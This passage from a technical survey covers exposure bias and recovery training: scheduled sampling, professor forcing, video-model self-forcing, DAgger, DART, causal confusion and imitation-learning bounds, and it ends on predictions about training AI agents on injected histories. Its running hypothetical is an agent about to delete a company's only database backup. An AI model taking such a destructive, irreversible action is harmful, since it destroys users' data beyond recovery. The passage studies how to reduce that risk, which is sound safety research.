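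KL[P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)] + ε × E_P KL[P(x₂ | x₁) ‖ Q(x₂ | x₁)] + (1 − ε) × E_Q KL[P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂ | x₁)]

where E_P averages over first symbols from the data and E_Q over first symbols from the model. The middle term comes from the heads, and is zero if the model predicts x₂ correctly from x₁. The last term comes from the tails. There the model never sees the true first symbol, so its targets follow the overall distribution of second symbols, P(x₂), and the term is zero only if the model ignores x₁. Unless the two symbols are independent, no model can make both terms zero, and the lowest total lies at a compromise between them.

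Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a model to learn which symbols are common at each position and to ignore its earlier outputs. In the extreme case, a recurrent network would use its memory "merely to implement a simple counter". Such a model recovers easily from its mistakes because its earlier outputs don't affect later ones.

A speech recognition experiment by Bengio and colleagues had already produced a similar result. Their model labelled each short slice of a recording with a speech sound, given the audio and the previous label. They measured how many slices it mislabelled when it received the true previous labels and when it used its own. The two columns come from different sets of recordings.

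| ε during training | Errors with true previous labels | Errors with its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (teacher forcing) | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| 0.9, falling to 0.5 | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| 0.5, falling to 0 | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| 0.25, falling to 0 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| 0 (always its own labels) | 34.6% | 35.8% |

A speech sound usually lasts for several slices, so under teacher forcing the model could do well by copying the previous label. In free running, copying repeats mistakes, and the error rate was three times as high. The models in the last three rows made about as many errors with true labels as with their own, so they must have made little use of the previous label. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that the model trained only on its own labels got nearly all its information from the audio.

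Ignoring the prefix was a good policy in that task because the audio contains most of what the model needs. A model writing a story, or an agent that has to remember which files it has changed, can get the information it needs only from the prefix.

This difference may also help explain why an inconsistent method won a captioning contest. Suppose the model in the two-string example first received an instruction specifying which string to write, AA or BB. The instruction would determine both letters, so a model that followed it perfectly would have the lowest possible loss for any ε. Leaving the target unchanged does less harm the more the input determines the output. In speech recognition the input nearly determines the output, and in captioning the photo at least narrows down the caption. Parsing fits this explanation only partly. The sentence determines the tree, but training only on the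 model's own symbols produced strings that often weren't valid trees, probably because the model never got past its random early outputs.

Huszár's less flattering guess is that training stopped before the model had fully converged and happened to leave it at a good point. Both explanations could be true. The proof applies to a perfect learner, which has no exposure bias because its own text has the same distribution as the real text. A method with the wrong end point can still improve a model that is far from perfect.

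### Targets for the state the model has reached

The bias disappears if the target depends on the prefix the model has. In the two-string language, the correct letter after A is A, whichever string the procedure took from the data. With targets chosen this way, all 400 targets after the prefix A are A, and the best model again writes only AA and BB.

Parsing researchers had such a rule before scheduled sampling existed. In 2012 Goldberg and Nivre published a *dynamic oracle*, which Bengio and colleagues mention as related work that adapts the targets to the model's decisions. A conventional oracle lists the actions that build the correct tree from the start, so it doesn't specify what a parser should do after departing from that list. A dynamic oracle gives the best action for any state the parser reaches. After a mistake, that is the action that lets the parser still build as much of the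 correct tree as possible. A program can compute this action because it has the correct tree for comparison and the parser has only a few possible actions.

For most tasks, such as captioning, no program can compute the correct continuation of a sequence that has started in an unexpected way. This is why DAgger relies on an expert.

*CausalGloss* (2026) describes a task simple enough for a rule to handle. The system converts spoken Mandarin into glosses, written labels for American Sign Language signs, while the speaker is still talking. At each moment, a model either waits for more speech or writes the next gloss. Under teacher forcing, the model never falls behind, but in use a single unnecessary wait can leave glosses overdue, a situation that never occurred in training.

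The remedy is to add four kinds of history in which the model has fallen behind. In three, the speaker has finished and the model has written nothing, half the glosses, or all but the latest one due. In the fourth, the speaker is still talking and several glosses are due. The target is always to write the next overdue gloss. The loss covers only that action and its gloss, so the model practises catching up without learning to fall behind.

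Each of these injected histories has a target that fits it, and the system's developers could produce them easily because the right action depends only on which glosses are due. Few agent tasks are like this. For example, when an agent has found what seems to be the only copy of a database, the right next step depends on what the user wants and what else is on the disk.

### Professor forcing

Huszár suspected that bad samples came mainly from the training loss, and that the unfamiliar prefixes were a symptom. Minimising the usual loss on real text amounts to minimising KL[P ‖ Q], where P is the distribution of real text and Q is the model's. This penalises a model severely for giving real text a low probability, but much less for giving unrealistic text a high probability.

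The two-string language shows the effect if the model is too simple to make the second letter depend on the first. Under the usual loss, the model does best by picking each letter at random, which makes half of its strings wrong. If it minimised the reverse measure, KL[Q ‖ P], it would do best by always writing AA or always writing BB. Every string would then be correct, but the model would never write the other string in the language.

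Huszár prefers the reverse measure for systems that have to produce realistic text, but it is hard to use because it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes. Adversarial training is a practical compromise between the two measures. A second network, called a discriminator, learns to tell real samples from generated ones, and the model learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real.

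In professor forcing, Lamb and colleagues instead applied a discriminator to the network's internal activity, to detect whether the network was running on true text or on its own output. The network processes one batch of sequences under teacher forcing and another in free running. For each sequence, the procedure records the hidden states, the numbers the recurrent network carries from step to step, and in some experiments the output probabilities. The discriminator processes the whole record forwards and backwards, and outputs a probability D that the record came from teacher forcing.

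The model then trains on up to three losses together:

- −log P(true text), the usual teacher-forcing loss
- −log D(free-running record), which falls when the discriminator mistakes free running for teacher forcing
- −log(1 − D(teacher-forced record)), an optional loss that falls when the discriminator makes the opposite mistake

The discriminator trains at the same time to tell the two apart, and the method needs both networks to stay roughly matched in ability. A poor discriminator gives misleading feedback, so the model receives its feedback only while the discriminator is right more than 75 percent of the time. If its accuracy rises above 99 percent, the discriminator stops training until the model improves enough to bring that accuracy back down.

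This design avoids the problem Huszár found, because the model's own text has no target words that could fail to fit. A perfect model of the AA and BB language would behave identically in both modes, so the additional losses would not make it less accurate. A network that ignored its prefix would also behave identically in both modes, but its usual loss would be high, because the prefix makes the next letter predictable.

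Professor forcing produced uneven gains. When the model predicted English text one character at a time, the loss on held-out text fell from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, so the model gave the correct character a probability about 1.4 percent higher on average. Training took three times as long. Professor forcing made no difference when the model predicted the same text word by word, or on audio when the training sequences were shorter than 100 steps.

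Like perplexity, bits per character doesn't measure how well a model does when it runs on its own outputs. Lamb and colleagues interpret the gain as regularisation, meaning better generalisation from limited data.

The better evidence comes from human judgments of long outputs. In one experiment, the models trained on handwriting sequences of 50 pen movements and then generated sequences of 1,000. During training, the professor-forced model also ran on its own outputs for the full 1,000 movements, and the discriminator evaluated the results in segments of 50. Forty-eight volunteers compared pairs of samples without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred professor forcing in 77 percent of 768 comparisons, though usually slightly. In another experiment, 29 listeners rated synthetic chanting on a scale from 1 to 3. Professor forcing averaged 2.20 and teacher forcing 1.30, though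 each listener heard only five samples of each.

Professor forcing also brought the network's hidden states under teacher forcing and in free running closer together. In the chanting model, the average distance between them fell from 22.8 to 16.4, though a gap remained. The improvements people noticed were in long outputs, where errors have the most time to compound. The distance also matters for injected histories, because a network that processes true text and its own text differently may be able to tell them apart.

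### Simulation and speech

Scheduled sampling is still used in physical simulation, where a network learns to predict how a fluid or a wave changes from one moment to the next. *SMORE* (Li, Li and Pan, 2026) compresses the system's state into a short list of numbers and trains a network to predict how the list changes. During training, the prediction runs forward from the true starting point, and at each later time step the procedure may reset it to the true state. The probability of a reset decays exponentially as training goes on, so the network has to predict over longer stretches without correction. *Memory-Conditioned Flow-Matching for Stable Autoregressive PDE Rollouts* (2026) likewise describes choosing at random, at every step, whether the network's input is the true state or its own prediction, with the true next state as the target.

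Huszár's proof matters less in this setting because the starting point determines everything that follows. A perfect simulator would reproduce the recorded run, so no choice of ε would penalise it. Imperfect simulators still face a version of the problem if the system is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its state grow exponentially. Once a prediction has drifted, applying the system's laws to it no longer produces the next recorded state.

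Teutsch and Mäder compared training schedules on four chaotic systems, using a small recurrent network. Neither teacher forcing nor free-running training was reliably better. Teacher forcing led to ten times the error on one system, and free-running training led to eight times the error on another. Scheduled sampling beat the better of the two methods on two systems, by 46 and 15 percent, and was worse on the other two, by 11 and 22 percent.

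They then reversed the schedule, so that the network started on its own predictions and moved gradually to true inputs. This beat both pure methods on all four systems, by 2 to 76 percent. The comparison put the pure methods at a disadvantage, because each schedule's result is the best of a dozen settings, which could easily account for a gain of 2 percent. But the reversed schedule had no more settings than the normal one. Its success fits poorly with the usual explanation of scheduled sampling, that a model benefits from finishing its training under the conditions it will meet in use. Practice on its own errors seems to have helped the network even when most of that practice came early.

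Some speech synthesis training also keeps the targets unchanged. In *Bridging the gap between training and inference in LM-based TTS models* (2025), a model first predicts a recording's audio tokens from true prefixes. In further passes, most of the prefix comes from the model's own previous output, but the loss still compares every token with the true one at the same position. If the model's version runs slightly slow, that true token may belong to a later sound than the one the model has reached.

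### Video

Training on a model's own outputs has become most prominent in video generation. Many current video models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. To make video continuously, such a model can generate one frame or a short chunk of frames at a time, basing each on those before it. Small errors in colour or sharpness then carry over into later frames and grow.

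The lack of correct targets is a severe problem here. Ordinary denoising on the model's own frames would require the correct next frame after a sequence that never happened. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) and *Sparse Forcing* (2026) both point out that such pairs are generally unavailable.

*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) solved this much as professor forcing did, and names it as one of its inspirations. During training, the model generates a whole video from its own earlier frames, and the loss is computed on the video as a whole. In the main version, a large existing video model estimates how to change the result to make it look more like real video. A second network, trained on the new model's videos, estimates how to make the result more typical of those videos. The difference between the two estimates gives the direction of the update, so nobody has to supply a correct next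 frame. Another version uses a discriminator, as professor forcing did, but compares real and generated videos instead of hidden states.

They also trained models with the same loss but different earlier frames in the context. The table gives scores out of 100 on VBench, an automatic test of video quality and of how well a video matches its description.

| Earlier frames during training | Three frames at a time | One frame at a time |
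|---|---|---|
| True frames | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| True frames with added noise | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| The model's own frames | 84.31 | 84.26 |

A model that generates one frame at a time takes three times as many steps, and each step can build on earlier errors. With the extra steps, the model trained on true frames lost 4.2 points, while the model trained on its own frames lost almost none. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the prefix, because the choice of frames also changes what the loss measures. With true frames in the context, the loss is computed on videos that the model would not produce in use.

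Training with this method also took only about an hour and a half on 64 high-end processors, because it began from a model that could already generate video and each step took about as long as under teacher forcing. Huang and colleagues recommend this order in general, with fast parallel training on real data first and slower training on the model's own outputs afterwards. Developers train most language models in the same order, first on text and later by reinforcement learning.

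*AgentGarten* (2026) combines the two kinds of loss in a stage called Adversarial Forcing. Unlike scheduled sampling and Self Forcing, it also backpropagates through the frames that the model generated earlier. The model can then learn to avoid early flaws that cause problems later, as well as to continue from them. It cannot learn to avoid flaws in an injected history, because it did not generate them.

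Training a video model on its own frames prepares it mainly for videos about as long as those it trained on. According to *Rolling Forcing*, errors still build up severely beyond that length, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality declines in much longer videos. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Trajectory Forcing* that teacher forcing is still the standard first stage for such models, followed by training on their own videos. They add that colour shifts and blurring have appeared even in models trained on their own frames, so the mismatch between training and generation cannot be the only cause. Their method also gives the model partly denoised versions of its earlier frames. In 30-second videos, six times the training length, picture quality with this method changed by 1.38 points between the first and last five seconds, compared with 2.21 for Self Forcing.

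## What does DAgger guarantee, and when does it fail to help?

In DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", the learner acts, an expert gives the correct action for every state the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. Ross and colleagues introduced the method in 2011 and tested it on two video games and handwriting recognition.

### The algorithm

1. Start with an empty dataset and any first policy.
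2. In round i, run a mixture of expert and learner. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability βᵢ, and the learner's current policy chooses it otherwise.
3. Record every state that this mixture visits.
4. Ask the expert for the right action in each recorded state.
5. Add these pairs of states and actions to the dataset, keeping all the earlier ones.
6. Train the next policy on the whole dataset.
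7. After N rounds, return the policy that does best on validation data.

In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. The first round is then ordinary behaviour cloning, and the learner acts alone from the second round on. A slower decline in β can help because early policies make many mistakes and visit states that later policies will never reach.

Step 4 differs from scheduled sampling, which keeps the original target after the prefix has changed. In the disk-cleaning example, an expert who reads that the agent is about to delete the only backup would respond to that situation, probably by telling the agent to stop and ask the user. The learner's own choice appears in the data only as part of the state, never as a target.

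### From low regret to low cost

Retraining changes the policy, which changes the states it reaches, and nobody has labelled those yet. It isn't obvious that this process ever settles down. Ross and colleagues show that it does by treating training as a repeated game. In round i the learner commits to a policy πᵢ, and its score is its loss on the states that πᵢ itself reaches. Write Lᵢ(π) for the loss of any policy π on those same states. The learner's average *regret* after N rounds is

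(1/N) × [L₁(π₁) + … + L_N(π_N)] − min over π of (1/N) × [L₁(π) + … + L_N(π)]

The first part is the average loss of the policies, each on its own states. The second is the loss, e, of the single policy that best fits all the collected states. A method is *no-regret* if the difference shrinks to zero as N grows. DAgger always picks the policy that would have done best on everything so far, which is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

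The policies have an average loss of at most e plus a small remainder, and at least one of them is no worse than the average. DAgger therefore guarantees that at least one policy has a loss of at most about e on the states it reaches itself. Behaviour cloning guarantees a low loss only on the expert's states. DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the task length T.

The guarantee requires that some policy available to the learner can match the expert across all the collected states, since otherwise e is large. It also requires a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) studies the case where the loss is the rate of wrong actions and the expert is not among the learner's possible policies. It proves that no method restricted to those policies can guarantee vanishing regret, but that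 a method that may choose at random among several of them can.

To infer a low total cost from a low loss, we need to know how recoverable a wrong action is. The exact measure is u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

If the learner acts for the first k steps and the expert finishes the task, the total cost is the expert's when k = 0 and the learner's when k = T. Raising k by one gives the learner one more decision, in a state it reached by itself. Averaged over the T steps, the learner chooses wrongly in these states with probability e, and a wrong choice adds at most u to the total cost. The learner's total cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most uTe.

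### Mistakes that cannot be undone

For a task in which each step costs at most 1, and a learner that errs once in 1,000 steps, the bound gives these values:

| Cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over | uTe for 100 steps | uTe for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (u = 1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 steps (u = 5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| The whole task (u = T) | 10 | 40 |

The last row equals the quadratic bound T²e for behaviour cloning, so DAgger's advantage on paper has disappeared.

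The reason is that the labels only DAgger supplies come from states after a mistake. Until its first mistake, the learner is in states that the expert could also have reached, and demonstrations can cover those. If the mistake was to delete the only copy of a database, an expert can still label the next state correctly ("stop, and tell the user"), and a learner that follows this advice may avoid further damage, but it won't get the database back. Only a better decision before the deletion could have prevented the loss.

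Recoverability depends on the expert as well as the environment. The same deletion does little harm if the expert knows of a copy on another server and can restore it. Ross and colleagues note that u stays small whenever the expert can return within a few steps to the kind of state it would normally be in.

### Racing, Mario and handwriting

The first experiment used *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game with a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A human steered with a joystick, and the learner was a linear function from an image of 25 by 19 pixels to a steering angle. Each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images.

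With behaviour cloning, more laps by the human did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were all much alike, and a good driver rarely shows how to recover near the edge of the track. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which switches at random among several policies, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The comparison is informative because all the methods received the same amount of data but differed in who was driving when the images were recorded.

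In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of Mario right up against one, and the cloned policy sometimes got stuck there. DAgger's early rounds collected such positions, the expert labelled them, and later policies learned to jump free. When the expert chose actions only in the first round, DAgger's policy travelled 2,980 units on average, on stages about 4,250 units long. Halving the expert's share of the actions each round instead gave an average of 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that the learner alone produced thousands of near-identical frames of Mario stuck in one place, while an occasional expert action freed him and made the data more varied. The difference is small, but it points to a weakness of purely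 on-policy data, which can be very repetitive when the policy is bad.

The third task was reading about 6,600 handwritten words letter by letter. A classifier that looked at each letter alone got 82 percent right. When it also received the previous letter, and was trained with the true one, it got 83.6 percent. DAgger, which trained it on its own guesses for the previous letter, raised this to 85.5 percent. DAgger needed no new human labels, because the image determines the correct letter regardless of the learner's earlier guesses. When the input determines the label in this way, a fixed target is always correct, which is nearly the case for scheduled sampling in speech recognition.

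### Forcing states without running the learner

DAgger is hard to use in most tasks. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists three problems: labelling is tedious for people, a physical robot may visit dangerous states while it is still bad at the task, and retraining after each round takes a lot of computing. Researchers in autonomous driving had found a way around all three long before DAgger existed.

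ALVINN, a neural network from around 1990, steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau reports in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that it learned from a human driver in under 5 minutes. A competent driver stays in the lane, so the camera never records the view from a car that is drifting off the road. According to slides from Interactive Systems Labs' *Lecture ALVINN*, the system created such views by making 14 more images from each camera image, shifted or rotated as if the van stood elsewhere on the road, and computed a steering direction for each. The network trained on a store of 200 images, and the system replaced 15 at a time. The system kept the store balanced because the network otherwise forgot what it had learned earlier and tended to keep steering right after a long right turn.

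NVIDIA used the same idea with more hardware. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes a system in which cameras on the left and right of the car recorded the road from off-centre positions while a person drove normally. Software transformed the nearest camera's image to simulate other shifts and rotations. The steering target for each image would bring the car back to the right position and direction within two seconds. After training, the network steered using only the central camera.

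These are injected states in the full sense, since neither the driver nor the network put the car there. Their targets are still correct because the developers know exactly how far they moved the viewpoint and can use geometry to work out how the car should return. The current image also contains nearly everything the decision depends on, so the developers don't have to invent a history to explain how the car got there. The method covers only errors that can be described geometrically. A skid, for example, changes the car's motion as well as its position, and a shifted photograph doesn't show the change in motion. The image transformation also assumes flat ground, so it distorts cars, poles and trees.

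DART instead obtains forced states by adding random noise to the expert's actions. While a person or program demonstrates the task, the noise changes each action before the robot carries it out. The robot drifts off course and the expert corrects it, so the data include recoveries. The loss compares the learner's action with the one the expert intended, so the learner isn't trained to reproduce the noise. The targets stay correct because the expert responds live to the states the noise produces.

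The amount and direction of the noise matter. Laskey and colleagues want the disturbed expert to visit the states that the trained robot will later visit, so they fit the noise to the robot's own errors:

1. The expert gives some demonstrations with an initial level of noise.
2. The robot trains on them.
3. The procedure compares the robot's actions with the expert's intended actions on demonstrations it has not trained on. The new noise gets the same average size and direction as these differences.
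4. The procedure scales the noise to the total error expected from the finished robot, and the expert gives more demonstrations.

If there are only a few possible actions, the rule in step 3 is simpler. It replaces the expert's action with a different one, chosen at random, at the same rate that the robot disagrees with the expert.

"DART: Noise Injection for Robust Imitation Learning" compared DART with DAgger and behavior cloning on four simulated walking and running robots. DART did as well as DAgger on all four, and cloning fell short on two. On the humanoid, the most complex robot, the expert earned only 5 percent less reward than usual when DART added noise to its actions during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80 percent less than the expert. Noise of equal size in every direction, not fitted to the robot's errors, did poorly and led to unsafe policies.

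Four people taught a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Policies trained on 40 ordinary demonstrations succeeded 49 percent of the time. When 30 of the 40 demonstrations contained fitted noise, success rose to 79 percent, and with twice as much noise it was 72 percent. Laskey and colleagues suspect that the larger disturbances were too large for the demonstrators to handle.

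DART is the closest of these methods to training on injected mistakes, and its results are encouraging because the learner could learn to recover without acting during training. But DART modelled the mistakes on the learner's errors and updated them as the learner changed, rather than choosing them arbitrarily. The model was also crude, because the noise had the same distribution in every state, whereas a real learner may go wrong only at one particular bend.

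### Copying the previous action

A policy can have a low loss on an expert's demonstrations and still have learned the wrong rule. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. When that network drives the car, it never brakes, because the light stays off until the brake is applied. A network whose input excludes the dashboard has to use the presence of pedestrians instead, and it drives better even though it has less information. De Haan et al. call the first network's error causal confusion, meaning that the learner relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

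The most common misleading clue is the previous action. Suppose a driver alternates between braking for 20 steps and driving for 20 steps. A policy that repeats the previous action is right 95 percent of the time on the driver's data, and is wrong only when the driver switches. When that policy drives by itself, it starts without braking, so it never brakes.

When the learner drives, its previous action is "don't brake" at every step where there is a reason to brake, while the expert's label is "brake", so copying the previous action is wrong on all 20 steps. One round of DAgger therefore adds many examples that contradict the copying rule, whereas the expert's own driving contains only one each time the action changes.

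De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input in five standard control tasks. In the Atari games, they printed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies trained with and without the previous action both reached almost zero error on held-out expert data, but those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well, or failed completely. In *Pong*, they scored lower even though their validation loss was also lower.

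They also cite a driving experiment by other researchers in *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it, but drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs. The training data already included disturbances of the expert, much as in DART, so forced deviations alone did not prevent the problem there.

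Statistics on expert data can't reliably identify which input the learner should ignore. In a task where a weak car has to climb a hill, the expert's next action shared 0.65 bits of information with its previous action, which is more than it shared with one of the two inputs the expert really used (0.38 bits) and slightly less than it shared with the other (0.71 bits). De Haan and colleagues therefore train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then try out subsets in the environment and keep those that earn the most reward. This took tens of episodes in the simpler tasks. DAgger also solved the problem, but it needed hundreds of expert labels for the hill task and tens of thousands for a one-legged hopping robot.

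Another test changes only where an episode starts and needs no further expert queries. A forced state can reveal a false rule this way if it separates the misleading clue from the real cause. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the results of such tests to decide which inputs to hide from the learner. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested the method on two simple control systems where the inputs were already neatly separated.

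No general remedy has emerged that takes few resources. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with the previous action, and its method can work from recorded data alone because the clue to suppress is known in advance. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each known form of the problem has needed its own fix, and that asking the expert during the learner's own runs remains the general but resource-intensive remedy. The same paper describes a case that more data can't solve, in which a network learns the difference between an operator's action and a base model's action while also receiving the base action as input. Because the base action is part of the target, copying it is part of the exact solution.

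### How much data each method needs

The bounds so far take the error rate e as given. But a developer usually has a fixed number of demonstrations and wants to know how good the resulting policy can be. Later theoretical results on this question are much more favourable to behaviour cloning.

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that for every learning method that sees N episodes of T steps, there is a task with S states on which it is expected to do worse than the expert by at least about ST²/N, even if the learner can act for itself and query the expert at every step. In a state that no episode has visited, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads, and in the worst case a wrong guess ruins the rest of the episode. When the expert always acts the same way in the same state, behaviour cloning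 from ordinary demonstrations already achieves ST²/N, so being able to query the expert doesn't help in the worst case.

This doesn't contradict Ross and colleagues, because in the worst case mistakes are hard to undo and u is close to T. Rajaraman and colleagues also point out that the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth is easy to learn, since behaviour cloning can solve it perfectly from a single demonstration. A policy with a given error rate can do very badly on that example, but no sensible method would produce that policy.

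Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, went further. They showed that behaviour cloning can avoid quadratic growth altogether if the learner's *policy class*, the set of all policies it could represent, contains the expert. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows, for policies that always act the same way in the same state:

1. Take a policy that departs from the expert somewhere in a share r of all runs. It agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−rn).
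2. With M policies in the class, the chance that any policy with a share above r survives this test is at most M × exp(−rn). For a million policies and 10,000 demonstrations, this is 5 percent at r = 0.0017. So with 95 percent confidence, every policy that fits the demonstrations departs from the expert in at most 0.17 percent of runs. The task length does not appear.
3. Until they first disagree, learner and expert are in the same states. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, so the 0.17 percent also holds in actual use.
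4. Even if such a run fails completely, it costs at most T. The expected extra cost is at most 0.0017 × T, which is 0.17 for 100 steps and 0.34 for 200.

The older analysis started from the average error per step and assumed that each error could ruin a different run. Counting errors by whole run instead of by step avoids this assumption. Foster and colleagues extend the argument to policies that assign probabilities to actions, provided that training minimises log loss, as teacher forcing does.

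With a cost of at most 1 per step and constant factors left out, the guarantees for n demonstrations or episodes compare like this:

| Method | Bound on the extra cost |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, older analysis | T² × ln M / n |
| DAgger | uT × ln M / n |
| Behaviour cloning with log loss | T × ln M / n |

DAgger's bound is better than the one in the last row only if u is below 1, meaning that a wrong action adds less than one step's worth of loss. Foster and colleagues also proved that no method, with or without queries, can improve on that last-row bound for all policy classes, even on tasks where u = 1.

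The result depends on the learner using the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, ln M grows with T and the quadratic growth returns. DAgger can help in this setting, which is the one the older results cover. The result also depends on the expert being consistent. If the expert acts partly at random, as people and language models do, the number of demonstrations can grow with T² for every method, including those that query the expert. The number grows only in proportion to T if no single action, better or worse than the expert's, changes the outcome much.

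In their experiments, the learner had the same architecture as the expert, so the policy class contained the expert by design. The learner's shortfall in a walking simulation and in the Atari game *BeamRider* did not grow as the episodes got longer. Laskey and colleagues had also given their simulated learners the expert's architecture, and cloning still fell behind DAgger on two of four tasks. But their learners received only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration and had to output continuous joint movements. The continuous outputs matter because *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the errors of simple cloning methods can then grow exponentially with task length. A continuous action almost never matches the expert's exactly, so an argument that relies on counting runs without any disagreement does not apply.

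Foster and colleagues give two invented tasks where running the learner helps for reasons unrelated to length. In the first, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action repairs any mistake in the first. Cloning needs very many demonstrations to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger needs only a few episodes to learn the repair. In the second task, one state reveals which of two possible experts the learner should imitate. The expert never visits that state, so the demonstrations don't include it, and DAgger doesn't visit it either because it only follows its current policy. A method that deliberately forces a visit to the state learns at once which expert to imitate, which neither the expert's runs nor the learner's own would teach.

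### When the learner cannot match the expert

Often no policy in the learner's policy class matches the expert, so some error remains however much data the learner has. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls this *misspecification error*. It arises when a small model imitates a larger one, or when the expert knows something the learner can't observe. DAgger's best-known successes came in such settings. In the kart-racing task, the expert was a person and the learner was a linear function of a few hundred pixels. In the Mario task, the expert could read internal game state that the learner couldn't observe.

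Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that error growth then returns, even for the log loss. Suppose a learner has to choose between two imperfect language models for texts of 1,000 tokens. Model A is perfect on 999 texts in 1,000 and has 1 extra unit of log loss per token on the remaining one. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere, with an extra loss of 0.0009 per token on all texts. The average extra loss per text is 1 for A and 0.9 for B, so training on next-token prediction selects B. But A would write flawless text almost every time, while B's small errors affect every text and add up over its length.

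A model can be judged by how far the distribution of its texts is from the true one. On this measure, next-token prediction can choose a model that is worse than the best available one by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Changing the loss can't reduce this growth as long as the loss is a sum of separate terms for each token or step. Losses of this kind include those that online imitation methods use, so querying an expert doesn't automatically solve the problem. A method that avoids the growth exists in principle, but it is far too slow to use. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth entirely, even for a simple class of models.

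Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, found a case where running the learner does help even though it can't match its expert. Their learner has to represent the expert's *value function* instead of its policy. The value function gives the total reward to expect from each action if the expert takes over afterwards. A policy that imitates the expert must reproduce all its choices, including arbitrary ones such as passing an obstacle on the left when the right would do equally well. The value function treats both sides alike, so it can be much simpler. The reward lost to a mistake, u, is a difference between two of its values.

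Their algorithm, OVI, assumes only that the learner can represent this function. It trains the policy for the first step, runs it to reach the states of the second step, asks the expert what to do there, and continues until the end of the task. The expert reveals its actions but not their values, so at each step OVI looks for a policy that would do nearly as well as the expert under every value function the learner considers possible.

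Viano and colleagues also proved that recorded demonstrations can't replace the queries. Without further assumptions, any method that uses only demonstrations needs more data as the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy grows. A learner that aims only to match the expert's reward will reach states the expert didn't, and the demonstrations don't show what to do there.

In simulated control tasks, the learner's network was made smaller while the expert's stayed at 64 units per layer. OVI did better than behaviour cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that didn't query the expert, and its lead was largest when the learner was much smaller than the expert. DAgger also queried the expert on the learner's own states, but its learner still had to copy the expert's every choice. In these tests, correct labels on those states were not enough for a learner too small to reproduce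 them.

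## What do these results predict for recovery learned from injected agent histories?

DAgger's guarantee depends on labelling the states that the learner reaches by itself. A developer who injects histories gives up that guarantee, usually because the dangerous moments are too rare to wait for. The seven predictions below about the effects of doing this are inferences from standard results about simpler learners, so experiments on agents could still prove any of them wrong. Each applies to the agent from the disk-cleaning example, which is about to delete what seems to be the only backup of a company database.

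### Entering a hazardous state and getting out of it

An agent does this kind of harm only if it enters a hazardous state and then fails to get out:

chance of harm = chance of entering × (1 − recovery rate)

The *recovery rate* is the share of runs entering a hazardous state that end safely. Suppose 1 run in 500 reaches the point of deleting the only backup, and the untrained agent stops in half of those runs. The table compares some possible effects of training.

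| Effect of training | Runs that enter, per 10,000 | Recovery rate | Harmful runs, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Better recovery from the agent's own histories | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Better recovery from injected histories only | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Fewer entries | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Better recovery, but more entries | 100 | 90% | 10 |

Practice on injected histories directly changes only the recovery rate. A developer who measures only that rate can't distinguish the agent that does harm in 2 runs from the one that enters hazards five times as often and does as much harm as before.

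Recovery also cannot help when the agent has no later step at which to pull back. If the agent decides on the deletion and carries it out in a single message in 4 of the 20 runs, at least 4 runs will be harmful however good its recovery becomes. On long tasks, an agent that recovers keeps working and may get into trouble again. If it has a 90 percent chance of recovering each time, it gets through five hazards safely only 59 percent of the time.

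### 1. Recovery carries over only as far as the injected histories cover the agent's own

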